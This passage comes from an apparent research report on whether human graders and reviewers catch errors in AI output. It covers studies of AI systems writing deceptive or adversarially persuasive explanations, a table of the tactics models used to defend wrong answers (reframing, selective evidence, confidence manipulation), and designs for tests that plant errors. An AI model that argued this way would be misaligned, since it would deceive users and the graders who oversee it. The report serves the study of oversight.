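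Some evidence comes from the treatment of real patients, though it concerns older software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly interpreted as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. The software gave no persuasive argument for its interpretation, so automation bias can affect care even without fluent reasoning.

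Long-term use of AI may also make clinicians worse at working without it. Van Zyl describes a study of endoscopists who had used AI extensively to detect abnormalities during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22 percent of colonoscopies, down from 28 percent before they began using AI. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. If AI use caused the decline, doctors would become less able to check its advice the longer they relied on it.

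## Explanations written to deceive

Some of the wrong diagnoses in the medical studies were a model's own mistakes, and researchers inserted others. A model can also argue for an answer that somebody else chose, or follow an instruction to mislead the reader. A grader often cannot tell from the text which of these happened.

### Mistakes, assigned answers and deliberate deception

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Honest mistakes do not fit this definition because they are not deliberate. The sneaky prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained to write convincing wrong solutions comes much closer to fitting it. Training on human ratings may also produce misleading answers, even though nobody asks for them.

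A model that defends an assigned answer falls somewhere in between. For example, if a student gives a chatbot a wrong answer and asks why it is right, the model may produce a good argument without ever assessing the answer.

The difference affects what a checker can find. When a model works towards an answer and goes wrong, its explanation may contain the faulty step or contradict itself. When the model starts with the answer, it can pick facts that support that answer and leave out the rest, as in the earlier pneumonia example. Existing tests cover such omissions poorly. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) reviewed 50 benchmarks and found that they focus far more on fabrication than on omission.

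The side a model has to defend also matters. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models arguing for a true position made false statements 4.8 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for people. Most of the models' falsehoods were wrong details in otherwise correct arguments. A grader who accepted such an argument would reach the right verdict but miss the error.

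### Wrong verdicts on news headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more a wrong verdict sways people when it comes with an explanation. In the online experiment, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. Half the verdicts were wrong. About half the participants saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw an explanation.

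GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing the sentence "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" for each headline. Danry and colleagues call an explanation deceptive if it supports a wrong verdict. But they assigned GPT-3 the verdict and did not tell it to mislead anyone, so these explanations are not deceptive in the stricter sense.

The table gives average final ratings, calculated by adding up the coefficients in the paper's regression.

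| Headline | AI verdict | Verdict only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Correct | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False | Wrong | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | Correct | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | Wrong | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The wrong verdict alone caused most of the shift in ratings. Adding an explanation moved ratings another quarter of a point in the wrong direction, enough for participants to rate false headlines slightly above true ones. The average rating for false headlines was still below the midpoint of 3, so participants leaned towards disbelieving them.

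The paper's text gives a larger figure, 0.72, for the extra effect of explanations on true headlines, but that coefficient combines two changes. Explaining a correct verdict widened the gap between ratings of true and false headlines by 0.22 points, and explaining a wrong verdict shrank it by 0.50. By these figures, explanations would help people overall only if more than about 69 percent of the verdicts were correct. This assumes people would react to each explanation the same way if the system were right more often.

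Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. On false headlines, ratings moved by an average of 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. The researchers suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible, but a simpler possibility is that the ratings had more room to rise than to fall. Someone who first rates a false headline 2 can lower the rating by only 1 point on reading that it is false, but can raise it by 3 on reading that it is true. The larger change therefore does not show that the deceptive explanations were better arguments.

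*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes a parallel experiment in which about 610 people rated trivia statements. A wrong verdict alone raised the average rating of false statements from 2.29 to 3.48, and adding an explanation made no difference. Participants said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines, which may be why the verdict was enough.

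At least one trivia example had the wrong reference label. The researchers counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true, so they classed an explanation as deceptive even though it correctly said that flight recorders are bright orange.

### Whether logic, reasoning skill or knowledge helped

Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict. For example, GPT-3 generated the explanation that a true headline about Joe Biden visiting American troops in Poland was false because he had never visited troops there. This is valid, although the premise is false. GPT-3's explanation supporting a false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza" was based on a bus tour with a different name. It is invalid because the tour could exist without the headline being true.

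When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, the average rating was 2.58 with a valid explanation and 2.35 with an invalid one. With no explanation, it was 2.39, so invalid explanations seem to have added nothing. For true headlines, validity made no detectable difference.

Danry and colleagues take this as a reason to teach people logic, but their experiment included no such training. They also used only 28 headlines and gave each one a single deceptive explanation, so they could not compare a valid and an invalid argument for the same headline. One of the false headlines with an invalid explanation claimed that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce after her husband said he was gay, which many readers would have doubted whatever the AI wrote.

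Graders can still check whether an explanation supports the answer. This takes no outside knowledge, and it would have exposed the argument about open-access journals in the first section. But a valid argument from a false premise would pass, and a grader who rejected every invalid argument would reject some correct answers too. For example, GPT-3 defended a true headline about the broadcaster Newsmax's plans to expand with the invalid argument that Newsmax supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager.

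Participants who scored higher on three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people resist an obvious but wrong answer, were not significantly better at resisting deceptive explanations. Three questions measure reasoning skill only roughly, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that people confident in their own knowledge were in some cases more influenced by misleading reasoning. This result is easy to overstate, because deceptive explanations removed most of the apparent protection from knowledge but did not turn it into a disadvantage. In the regression, participants who rated their knowledge one standard deviation higher rated false headlines 0.05 points lower when given deceptive explanations, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 points lower in the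 other three conditions.

Participants also rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, and an explanation may have made them feel better informed. These ratings are therefore a poor proxy for specialist training.

### Making a case for a wrong answer

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) chose the second-best answer to each of 500 multiple-choice common-sense questions and told language models to convince an audience that it was "definitely correct". Crowd workers rated how convincing the wrong answer was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5's.

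All three increases were statistically significant, but they are hard to interpret. The starting scores should have been similar because the workers had not yet read an explanation, yet they differed by up to 0.78 points, more than any of the increases. Agreement between raters was poor. Some of the wrong answers were also nearly right, so accepting them was hardly a mistake. For example, one question asked what the government sometimes has too much of, and the model had to defend "trouble".

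The study's catalogue of strategies is more useful. Ajwani and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to look for ten strategies in explanations of wrong answers to the commonsense questions and to a set of inference problems, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. The ranges cover the three models.

| Strategy | What the explanation does | Commonsense | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative advantage | Presents the answer as better than the others without proving it | 79–90% | 20–37% |
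| Selective evidence | Cites only data, quotations or studies that support the answer | 67–79% | 43–67% |
| Selective facts | Leaves out or plays down facts that favour the correct answer | 67–72% | 37–56% |
| Reframing | Changes the meaning of the question to suit the answer | 48–57% | 92–95% |
| Confidence manipulation | Expresses a high level of certainty | 38–65% | 62–78% |
| Detailed scenario | Describes a situation in which the answer would be right | 28–63% | 7–30% |
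| Logical fallacy | Uses faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 10–28% | 6–17% |
| Appeal to authority | Relies on an authority's support | 3–5% | 0–4% |
| Complex inference | Builds a long chain of deductions | 1–4% | 3–9% |
| Analogy | Compares the question with one where an unlikely answer was right | 1–3% | 1–4% |

One example of reframing comes from an inference problem. Its first sentence said that two boys in shorts and sandals were throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water, and its second said that two boys were throwing pebbles into water. The second plainly follows from the first. GPT-4 had to argue that the second neither followed from nor contradicted the first, so it pointed out that the second sentence omitted the boys' clothes and the path. Those omissions would matter if the question were whether the second sentence was a complete summary of the first. A grader can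 guard against reframing by rereading the original question after reading the explanation.

The other strategies are less useful as warning signs. Ajwani and colleagues asked the models for certainty and for reasons why the other options were wrong, so the models were partly following instructions. A good explanation of a correct answer may also compare options and leave out minor facts. The researchers did not count the strategies in explanations of correct answers, or test which strategies made readers more likely to believe a wrong answer. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may argue differently.

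### How persuasive current systems are

Newer AI systems are persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people across 18,978 conversations. On political issues, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance.

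The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (r = 0.05). However, participants were not asked to check the claims, so this correlation is not a detection rate.

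### Warnings, sources and second opinions

Danry and colleagues told participants only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive, so their experiment did not test a warning. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Such a label identifies the source of a message but is not a warning that its reasoning may be wrong. In the studies described earlier, more direct warnings weakened the effect of repetition but did not make the pool of nine clinicians more sceptical of GPT-4.

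People can miss errors even when they have access to sources. Participants in the study of hedged medical answers could search the web but still accepted many wrong answers. Every group had web access, so the study cannot show how much that access helped.

Some evidence supports asking people to think for themselves. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment in which limiting access to AI recommendations made people rely on them less when choosing food, though participants found the task more demanding. In another experiment they describe, people recognised logically flawed statements better when an AI system asked them questions than when an always-correct system gave them explanations. But forming an opinion first is not enough, because participants in Danry and colleagues' own study rated every headline before they saw the AI's verdict, and the wrong explanations still influenced them.

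The best evidence that a second opinion helps comes from the doctors' traffic-light trial, although it tested the light together with another cue. Ajwani and colleagues instead recommend having the AI argue for several answers, so that readers see what a one-sided case leaves out. They did not test this, but a simple calculation shows how it could help.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a grader finds the model's argument convincing 90 percent of the time when it defends the right one and 60 percent of the time when it defends the wrong one. If the grader sees only one argument, equally likely to defend either answer, a convincing argument will be for the right answer 60 percent of the time. If the grader sees both and the two impressions are independent, exactly one will be convincing in 42 percent of cases, and it will be for the right answer in 86 percent of those. In the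 other 58 percent of cases, the grader learns that the arguments don't settle the question and that the question needs a proper check. Debate between two models develops this idea of showing the grader both sides.

### From lay readers to expert graders

These experiments provide little evidence of how often experts accept wrong answers, because most participants were members of the public reading a few sentences about news, trivia, common sense or politics. A specialist would recognise more of the false premises, but might still miss a relevant fact that the explanation left out, especially in an unfamiliar case.

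Researchers also assigned the positions that the models argued for. Mistakes in ordinary AI answers are more often unintentional, and some may be easier to spot because the model wasn't arguing for a fixed conclusion. It would therefore be wrong to use belief changes from these studies to correct a benchmark score.

The method is still useful for testing expert graders. Researchers can have a current model defend answers they know to be wrong, mix these defenses with genuine answers, and see which ones the graders accept. If graders catch most of the deliberate errors but miss the model's natural ones, persuasive writing is probably not their main problem.

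## Measuring detection with planted errors

Graders can reject a wrong answer without finding the error in it. To test whether graders find errors, researchers can plant the errors themselves, so they know what is wrong and where without needing experts to agree. That agreement can be hard to get. For one part of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues had two medical reviewers check 2,383 sentences from language models' arguments about surgery. At least one objected to 1,077 of them, but both objected to only 598.

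### Running the test

Researchers start with texts they have checked and believe to be sound. They insert errors into some of them, recording the place, type and severity of each, and leave the others untouched. Reviewers then read both kinds without knowing which texts contain planted errors or how many there are. Afterwards, scorers decide whether each reviewer's comments name the planted error.

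The untouched texts show how often reviewers raise false alarms. Suppose two reviewers each read 20 texts with a planted error and 20 without. Each rejects 16 of the flawed texts, but the first rejects 2 of the untouched ones and the second rejects 14. They look equally good on the flawed texts alone. With the untouched texts included, the first has a d′ of 2.12 and the second has 0.32, because the second rejects most texts whether or not they contain an error.

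A text with no planted error may still contain a natural one, so researchers should check each objection before counting it as a false alarm. Even carefully prepared material has this problem. Recchia and colleagues set aside 7 of 198 science questions because expert validators disagreed with the experts who had written them.

An overall detection rate can hide a failure to catch the most harmful errors. A reviewer who catches every misspelled name but misses every wrong dose may still have a high rate. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting separate rates for minor and serious errors.

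### Estimating how many errors remain

Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors reviewers have missed. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills, who suggested in internal memos that it be used on computer programs. Biologists count fish in a similar way. They add marked fish to a lake, make a catch, and use the share of marked fish in the catch to estimate how many fish the lake holds.

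Suppose researchers plant S errors, and reviewers find s of them along with n natural errors. If reviewers find both kinds at the same rate, then s/S = n/N, where N is the original number of natural errors, and so

N = nS / s.

Suppose reviewers find 8 of 20 planted errors and 12 natural ones. They found 40 percent of the planted errors, and the method assumes they also found 40 percent of the natural ones. The estimated number of natural errors is therefore 12 × 20 / 8 = 30, which leaves an estimated 18 unfound.

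The estimate is imprecise because it rests on so few errors. It would have been 27 if the reviewers had found one more planted error, and 34 if they had found one fewer. A 95 percent interval for a detection rate of 8 in 20 runs from about 22 to 61 percent, which corresponds to between 20 and 55 natural errors. Even that range ignores chance variation in how many natural errors the reviewers found. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate proper confidence limits for Mills's method. To measure a detection rate near 50 percent to within 10 points either way, researchers need almost 100 independent planted errors. Having more reviewers read the same 20 is a poor substitute, because those 20 may be unusually easy or hard.

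Researchers also have to remove the planted errors that nobody found. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a page of course notes, gives an example in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 natural ones. The formula estimates 300 natural faults in total, which leaves 81 in the program along with 27 planted ones.

### Whether planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones

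The estimate depends on reviewers finding planted and natural errors at the same rate. Suppose planted errors clash with the surrounding text, so reviewers find 40 percent of them but only 20 percent of the natural ones. The 12 natural errors they found would then come from a total of 60, and 48 would remain instead of the estimated 18. If planted errors were harder to find than natural ones, the formula would overestimate the number remaining.

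Software researchers have tested this assumption, with mixed results. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment with 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. Researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each version ran on average before it failed. Planted and natural errors were about equally hard to locate overall, but individual errors of the same type varied widely in difficulty, and planted errors occasionally corrected natural ones.

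Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, found that faults planted by hand were harder to detect than real ones, although the engineers who planted them had tried to make them realistic. The real faults all came from one program developed by the European Space Agency, while the hand-planted faults came from seven smaller programs. To compare the two kinds, the researchers had a computer generate faults in all eight programs by simple changes such as deleting a statement or swapping a plus for a minus. Sets of 100 automated tests detected these generated faults about as often as the real ones, but more often than the hand-planted ones.

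Both experiments revealed the errors by running programs. A person reading an argument may notice different things, so we can't infer from the results whether planted errors in AI answers are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Researchers can find out by giving the same reviewers some texts with planted errors and others with known natural ones. If the detection rates differ, researchers can still use the rate for planted errors to compare two groups of reviewers or two ways of helping them, but an estimate of the remaining errors based on that rate would be misleading.

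### Comparing two reviewers

Capture-recapture does without planted errors and uses the overlap between two reviewers who work independently. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, describe how software teams use it to decide whether to inspect a document again. If the first reviewer finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is

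N = n₁n₂ / m.

Suppose the reviewers find 12 and 10 errors, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, or half. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, there are 20 in total. Together they found 16 different errors, so 4 remain. This estimate can be biased when the numbers are this small. Chapman's correction, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 19.4.

The formula allows the reviewers to differ in skill, but it assumes that each reviewer is equally likely to find any of the errors and that one reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. But some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose a text has 10 obvious errors that each reviewer finds 90 percent of the time and 10 subtle ones that each finds 10 percent of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 10 errors and they share about 8.2, so the estimated total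 is 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12. Together they have found nearly 12 different errors, so almost none seem to be left to find, when there are actually about 8.

If an argument misleads both reviewers in the same way, its error appears on neither list and does not raise the estimate. The method is therefore least reliable for errors hidden by persuasive reasoning, which are the ones of most interest here.

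Other problems make the estimate too high. If one reviewer checks calculations and the other checks citations, they will find few of the same errors even if both are thorough. False alarms also raise the estimate. In the example with 12 and 10 errors, if each reviewer also reported three false alarms that the other didn't, the estimate would rise from 20 to more than 32.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that estimates of the number of defects in real inspections of software documents tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. A rough estimate may still be good enough for a decision. El Emam and Laitenberger give the example of inspectors who find 20 of a document's 30 defects, or 67 percent. If a method estimates the total at 24, they appear to have found 83 percent. Both figures are above 57 percent, so an organisation that requires inspectors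 to find at least that share would still be correct to pass the document. In their simulations, Chapman's formula was the best of six methods for deciding whether to inspect again.

Researchers can use planted errors to check whether two reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses 60 percent of the planted errors, and they miss them independently, there should be about 36 percent that neither reviewer catches. If neither catches 50 percent, a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of errors in the same texts is probably too low.

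### Wrong scores for teaching videos

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that grades teaching videos. Twelve people from universities in Taiwan, all with a degree and some teaching experience, watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI system's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers told them that the system could be wrong, but not that they had changed any of its scores.

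Dong and colleagues changed 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points. They later dropped eight of these because the correct score was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Of the remaining 26, 9 were too generous and 17 too harsh. For comparison, they used 80 unchanged AI scores that were within a point of the reference score.

An error counted as detected if a rater marked their agreement with the AI's score as 1 or 2. Raters detected 44 percent of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10 percent of the correct scores. Detection rose with the size of the error, from 29 percent for changes of two points to 41 percent for three and 55 percent for four. Raters caught inflated scores more often than harsh ones, 51 percent compared with 40 percent.

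A four-point change turns the best possible score into the worst or the reverse, so a detection rate of 55 percent seems low. But the raters often disagreed before they saw any AI scores, so some may have thought that a planted score was right. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If we count every score that a rater did not reject as accepted, t is 90 percent and f is 56 percent, which gives a d′ of 1.13 and a c of −0.72. The raters could tell good scores from bad ones to some extent, but they leaned toward accepting the AI's scores.

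Raters could also report low agreement without locating an error. They had already scored the same quality themselves, so they could reject a planted score just because it was far from their own. This would explain why larger errors were easier to catch, and it makes the task quite different from finding a faulty step in a proof.

After seeing the AI's scores, raters revised 21 percent of their ratings where the AI score was planted and 17 percent where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise bad output without changing their ratings. However, a rater who has already given a sound score has no reason to change it after seeing a wrong one from the AI. It is more useful to count how many raters the planted errors misled. Of the revised ratings in that group, 17 percent moved towards the planted score and away from the reference, or about 11 of the 312 ratings.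 The wrong scores therefore did little damage, possibly because raters had already committed to a view.

The same study includes a natural error that was much harder to find. The narrator of a video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA replicates in a stage called prophase I. It replicates before meiosis begins. The AI system caught the mistake, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge it. A planted error that needed the same kind of outside knowledge would not have passed the researchers' screening. Their detection rate may therefore be higher than the rate for errors that raters can find only if they know the subject.

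### Errors in drafted messages to patients

Doctors in the United States increasingly use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 such drafts and edit them before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors; on average, the doctors missed two thirds of these, and only one doctor corrected all four.

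Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth discussed stomach viruses when a child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only 5 of the 20 doctors caught that error.

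At least 13 doctors missed each error, but no more than 9 sent any one of the flawed drafts unedited, so at least 4 doctors edited each draft and left the error in. A hospital that took edits as proof of careful review would count these reviews as successes.

The two most dangerous errors were hard to find from the draft alone because its general advice could seem reasonable. Doctors had to compare the advice with the patient's symptoms and notice what was missing. The misspelled medicine name was visible in the draft itself, but most doctors missed that too. Persuasive reasoning can hardly explain a missed spelling mistake, so some of the failures probably came from quick or inattentive reading.

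The sample was small, so 13 misses out of 20 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 43 to 82 percent. Neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project specifies whether the researchers planted the errors or chose drafts in which the model had made them. The doctors wrote no verdicts or critiques, so some may have noticed a problem and considered it too minor to fix. This is plausible for the spelling mistake but not for the child with ketoacidosis.

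### A collection of annotated flaws

Researchers who don't want to write their own errors can use *FindTheFlaws*. Its five data sets differ in where the flaws came from and how precisely the labels identify them.

| Data set | Material | Source of the flaws | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems in mathematics, science, engineering and finance | GPT-4 altered correct solutions, and researchers revised them | Faulty step, with an explanation |
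| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 problems in biology, chemistry and physics | GPT-4 drafted wrong solutions, and experts revised most of them | First faulty step |
| Python650 | 648 programs, about half of them flawed | GPT-4 added a bug, which tests confirmed | A test that the program fails |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 answers to medical exam questions, 255 of them wrong by the key | GPT-4's own mistakes | Clinicians' comments |
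| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for assigned answers | Experts' verdicts on each sentence |

The collection includes both planted errors and errors a model made on its own, so researchers could give both kinds to the same graders. However, the data sets cover different subjects, so a difference in detection rates could come from the subject rather than from whether the error was planted.

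Recchia and colleagues also chose some of the material for its difficulty. For the flawed programs, they kept only bugs that GPT-4 missed when asked to check the code. We could therefore infer little about the detection of ordinary bugs from a detection rate on these programs.

### Writing subtle and realistic errors

For the science problems, Recchia and colleagues told their validators to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet and use a calculator. The solution also had to reach a wrong answer. Validators changed 165 of GPT-4's 198 drafts. Sometimes they could not write a good enough deceptive argument for any of the wrong options, so the researchers changed one. Contractors had similarly inserted subtle bugs into computer code to train CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques.

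These instructions suit a test of non-experts. A test of specialists needs errors that people in the field might overlook, and the best guide is a collection of mistakes that earlier graders missed. Error writers could imitate the faulty First Proof solutions by appealing to "standard arguments" at the hardest step, or they could leave out a telling symptom, as in the earlier pneumonia example.

A planted error also has to fit the rest of the text. If someone changes a number in step 4 but leaves step 5 unchanged, a reviewer can notice the contradiction without understanding the subject. The professionals in the study of answer length had this kind of clue, because the researchers had altered only the conclusions. When GPT-4 corrupted the TheoremQA solutions, it had to supply the wrong answer that followed from the error. Even so, four of the corrupted solutions ended with the correct answer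 by coincidence.

Differences in style can also reveal planted errors. If a person writes the faulty paragraph and a language model wrote the others, reviewers may learn to look for the change in style. Recchia and colleagues reduced this risk for the science problems by having GPT-4 draft both the correct and the flawed solutions. In other studies, researchers could reword passages of the untouched texts without changing their meaning, so that every text shows signs of editing.

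Researchers can also use planted errors to test directly whether persuasive wording makes mistakes harder to find. They can put the same error into a plain answer and a fluent, confident one, then randomly choose which version each expert sees. If experts detected the error less often in the fluent version, that would show that the wording made it harder to find. Natural errors rarely allow such a clean comparison, because answers written in different styles usually contain different mistakes too.

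### How the test changes vigilance

As in the medical vignette studies, frequent errors may make reviewers more suspicious than they would be at work, so the measured detection rate may be too high. In the radar work that inspired early tests with planted errors, this effect helped because false signals kept operators alert during long shifts.

The share of flawed texts affects what fraction of errors reviewers miss, even if every reviewer behaves sensibly. Suppose the graders in the earlier 100-answer example, with a d′ of 1.90, set their threshold to make as few mistakes as possible. If half the answers are wrong, they accept 17 percent of the wrong ones. If only 1 in 20 is wrong, the best threshold is much more lenient and they accept 73 percent, even though they are just as able to tell right answers from wrong ones. This calculation treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally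 bad, so graders who care more about missed errors should be stricter.

Biro and colleagues suggest that something similar happened to their doctors, who may have relaxed as they went along because most of the drafts had no error. Medical Economics reports that 90 percent of them said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance. Errors might be even rarer in everyday use, but the doctors would know that a real patient was going to read the reply.

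A warning can change behaviour too. This may be why the medical resident in *FindTheFlaws* agreed with GPT-4 less often after learning how badly it did. Dong and colleagues gave their raters a general warning, so we don't know how many errors the raters would have caught without one. A crude planted error can have the same effect, because anyone who spots it may guess the study's purpose and start looking for others. Researchers can check for this by comparing detection rates before and after each reviewer first finds an error.

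The most realistic design spreads a few planted errors over weeks of normal work. Reviewers can agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when they will happen. But errors planted at a realistic rate accumulate slowly. At 1 flawed answer in 20, a team needs 2,000 graded answers to collect 100 planted errors. A study with a higher share of flawed answers is shorter and cheaper, but it makes reviewers more vigilant than usual. Researchers can estimate the size of this effect by randomly assigning reviewers to batches with different shares of flawed answers.

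## Planted errors in journal peer review

Medical journals usually send a manuscript to a few specialists, who comment on its faults and recommend whether to publish it. By the late 1990s, researchers had begun testing these reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. People wrote the manuscripts, so the results show how many errors specialists miss when no AI is involved. Without that baseline, readers could wrongly attribute a low detection rate for AI answers to the AI's writing.

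### How many errors reviewers found

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and added eight weaknesses. They chose 420 reviewers from the journal's database, and 221 returned reports. On average, these reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) ran a larger trial with 609 BMJ reviewers, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They took three published reports of randomised trials about medical records and communication, subjects relevant to every branch of medicine. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each report. Reviewers who stayed in the trial received all three reports over several months. Two researchers counted the major errors each review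 identified, without knowing who had written it, and their counts agreed closely.

The overall averages come from a later paper on the same trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008).

| Test paper | Planted flaws counted | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
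| Schroter and colleagues, second | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

The small rise over the three BMJ papers does not show that reviewers improved with practice, because some received training after the first paper and the weaker ones tended to drop out. Reviewers who completed only the first review found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

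Doctors who checked AI-drafted messages to patients missed two thirds of the errors, about the same share as the BMJ's reviewers missed in papers written by people. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the similar rates show that missing two thirds of the errors in AI text isn't, by itself, evidence that the text is unusually deceptive.

Readers also miss errors in published work that nobody planted. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* describes a study in which researchers asked 260 readers, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a clinical trial report. A discrepancy was a pair of statements or results that could not both be true. On average, each reader found about two of the 39 discrepancies and missed 95 percent. The total of 39 includes only discrepancies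 that somebody found, so the true share missed could be higher.

A journal can use several reviewers, but this helps less than their average detection rate suggests. If each of three reviewers has a 30 percent chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, together they will find 66 percent of the errors. But if a third of the errors are fairly obvious, with a 70 percent chance of detection, and the rest are subtle, with a 10 percent chance, the three together will find only about half. Each reviewer still finds 30 percent on average, but they often find the same obvious errors.

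### Which flaws they caught and what they recommended

BMJ reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance so that the groups start out similar. If the assignment is biased, a difference in results may come from the patients and not the treatment. Reviewers may have caught this flaw most often because the assignment method is one of the first things that anyone trained to appraise trials looks for. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss major errors concerning a study's context.

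Many reviewers missed even the most visible error, biased randomisation, which undermined the whole trial. Over 60 percent of those who recommended rejecting a paper had identified it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not recommend rejection.

Schroter and colleagues considered all three papers so poor that reviewers should have recommended rejection. For the first paper, 70 percent of the reviewers who stayed in the trial recommended rejection, as did 58 percent of those who later dropped out. Reviewers were thus much better at judging the paper than at finding its errors. A reviewer can justify rejecting a paper after finding only one or two serious faults, even if they miss the other seven.

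We can't treat the remaining 30 to 42 percent as a false-acceptance rate. The published percentages combine reviewers who recommended publication after major revision with any who would have accepted the paper unchanged.

An editor who receives a recommendation to reject a paper may not notice how much the reviewer missed. If the authors correct the two or three faults the reviewer found and send the paper elsewhere, the new version still contains the others. It also looks better because it has already been through review.

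### What reviewers noticed but did not report

These trials count the errors reviewers reported, which may be fewer than they noticed. Reviewers judge a study's importance and clarity as well as its correctness. A reviewer who thinks a paper addresses a trivial question may say so and leave out a statistical fault. Another may notice a fault but consider it too small to mention.

Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to recommend rejection. This can't explain all the missed errors, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who did recommend it.

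The test conditions could have raised or lowered the number of errors that reviewers found. The BMJ's reviewers knew that the papers belonged to a study, and the journal did not pay them. Some may have made less effort than usual, while others may have tried harder because someone was watching. A few reviewers searched the literature and found the original articles. Some of these reviewers assumed that the paper must be good because it had been published, while others realised that somebody had tampered with their copy and looked harder for errors.

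Godlee and colleagues could partly check whether knowing about the study affected reviewers. One of their five groups received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know about the study, and another differed only in knowing about it. Reviewers in these two groups combined found an average of 1.9 weaknesses, in line with the other three groups. Separate averages for the two groups would have allowed a better comparison.

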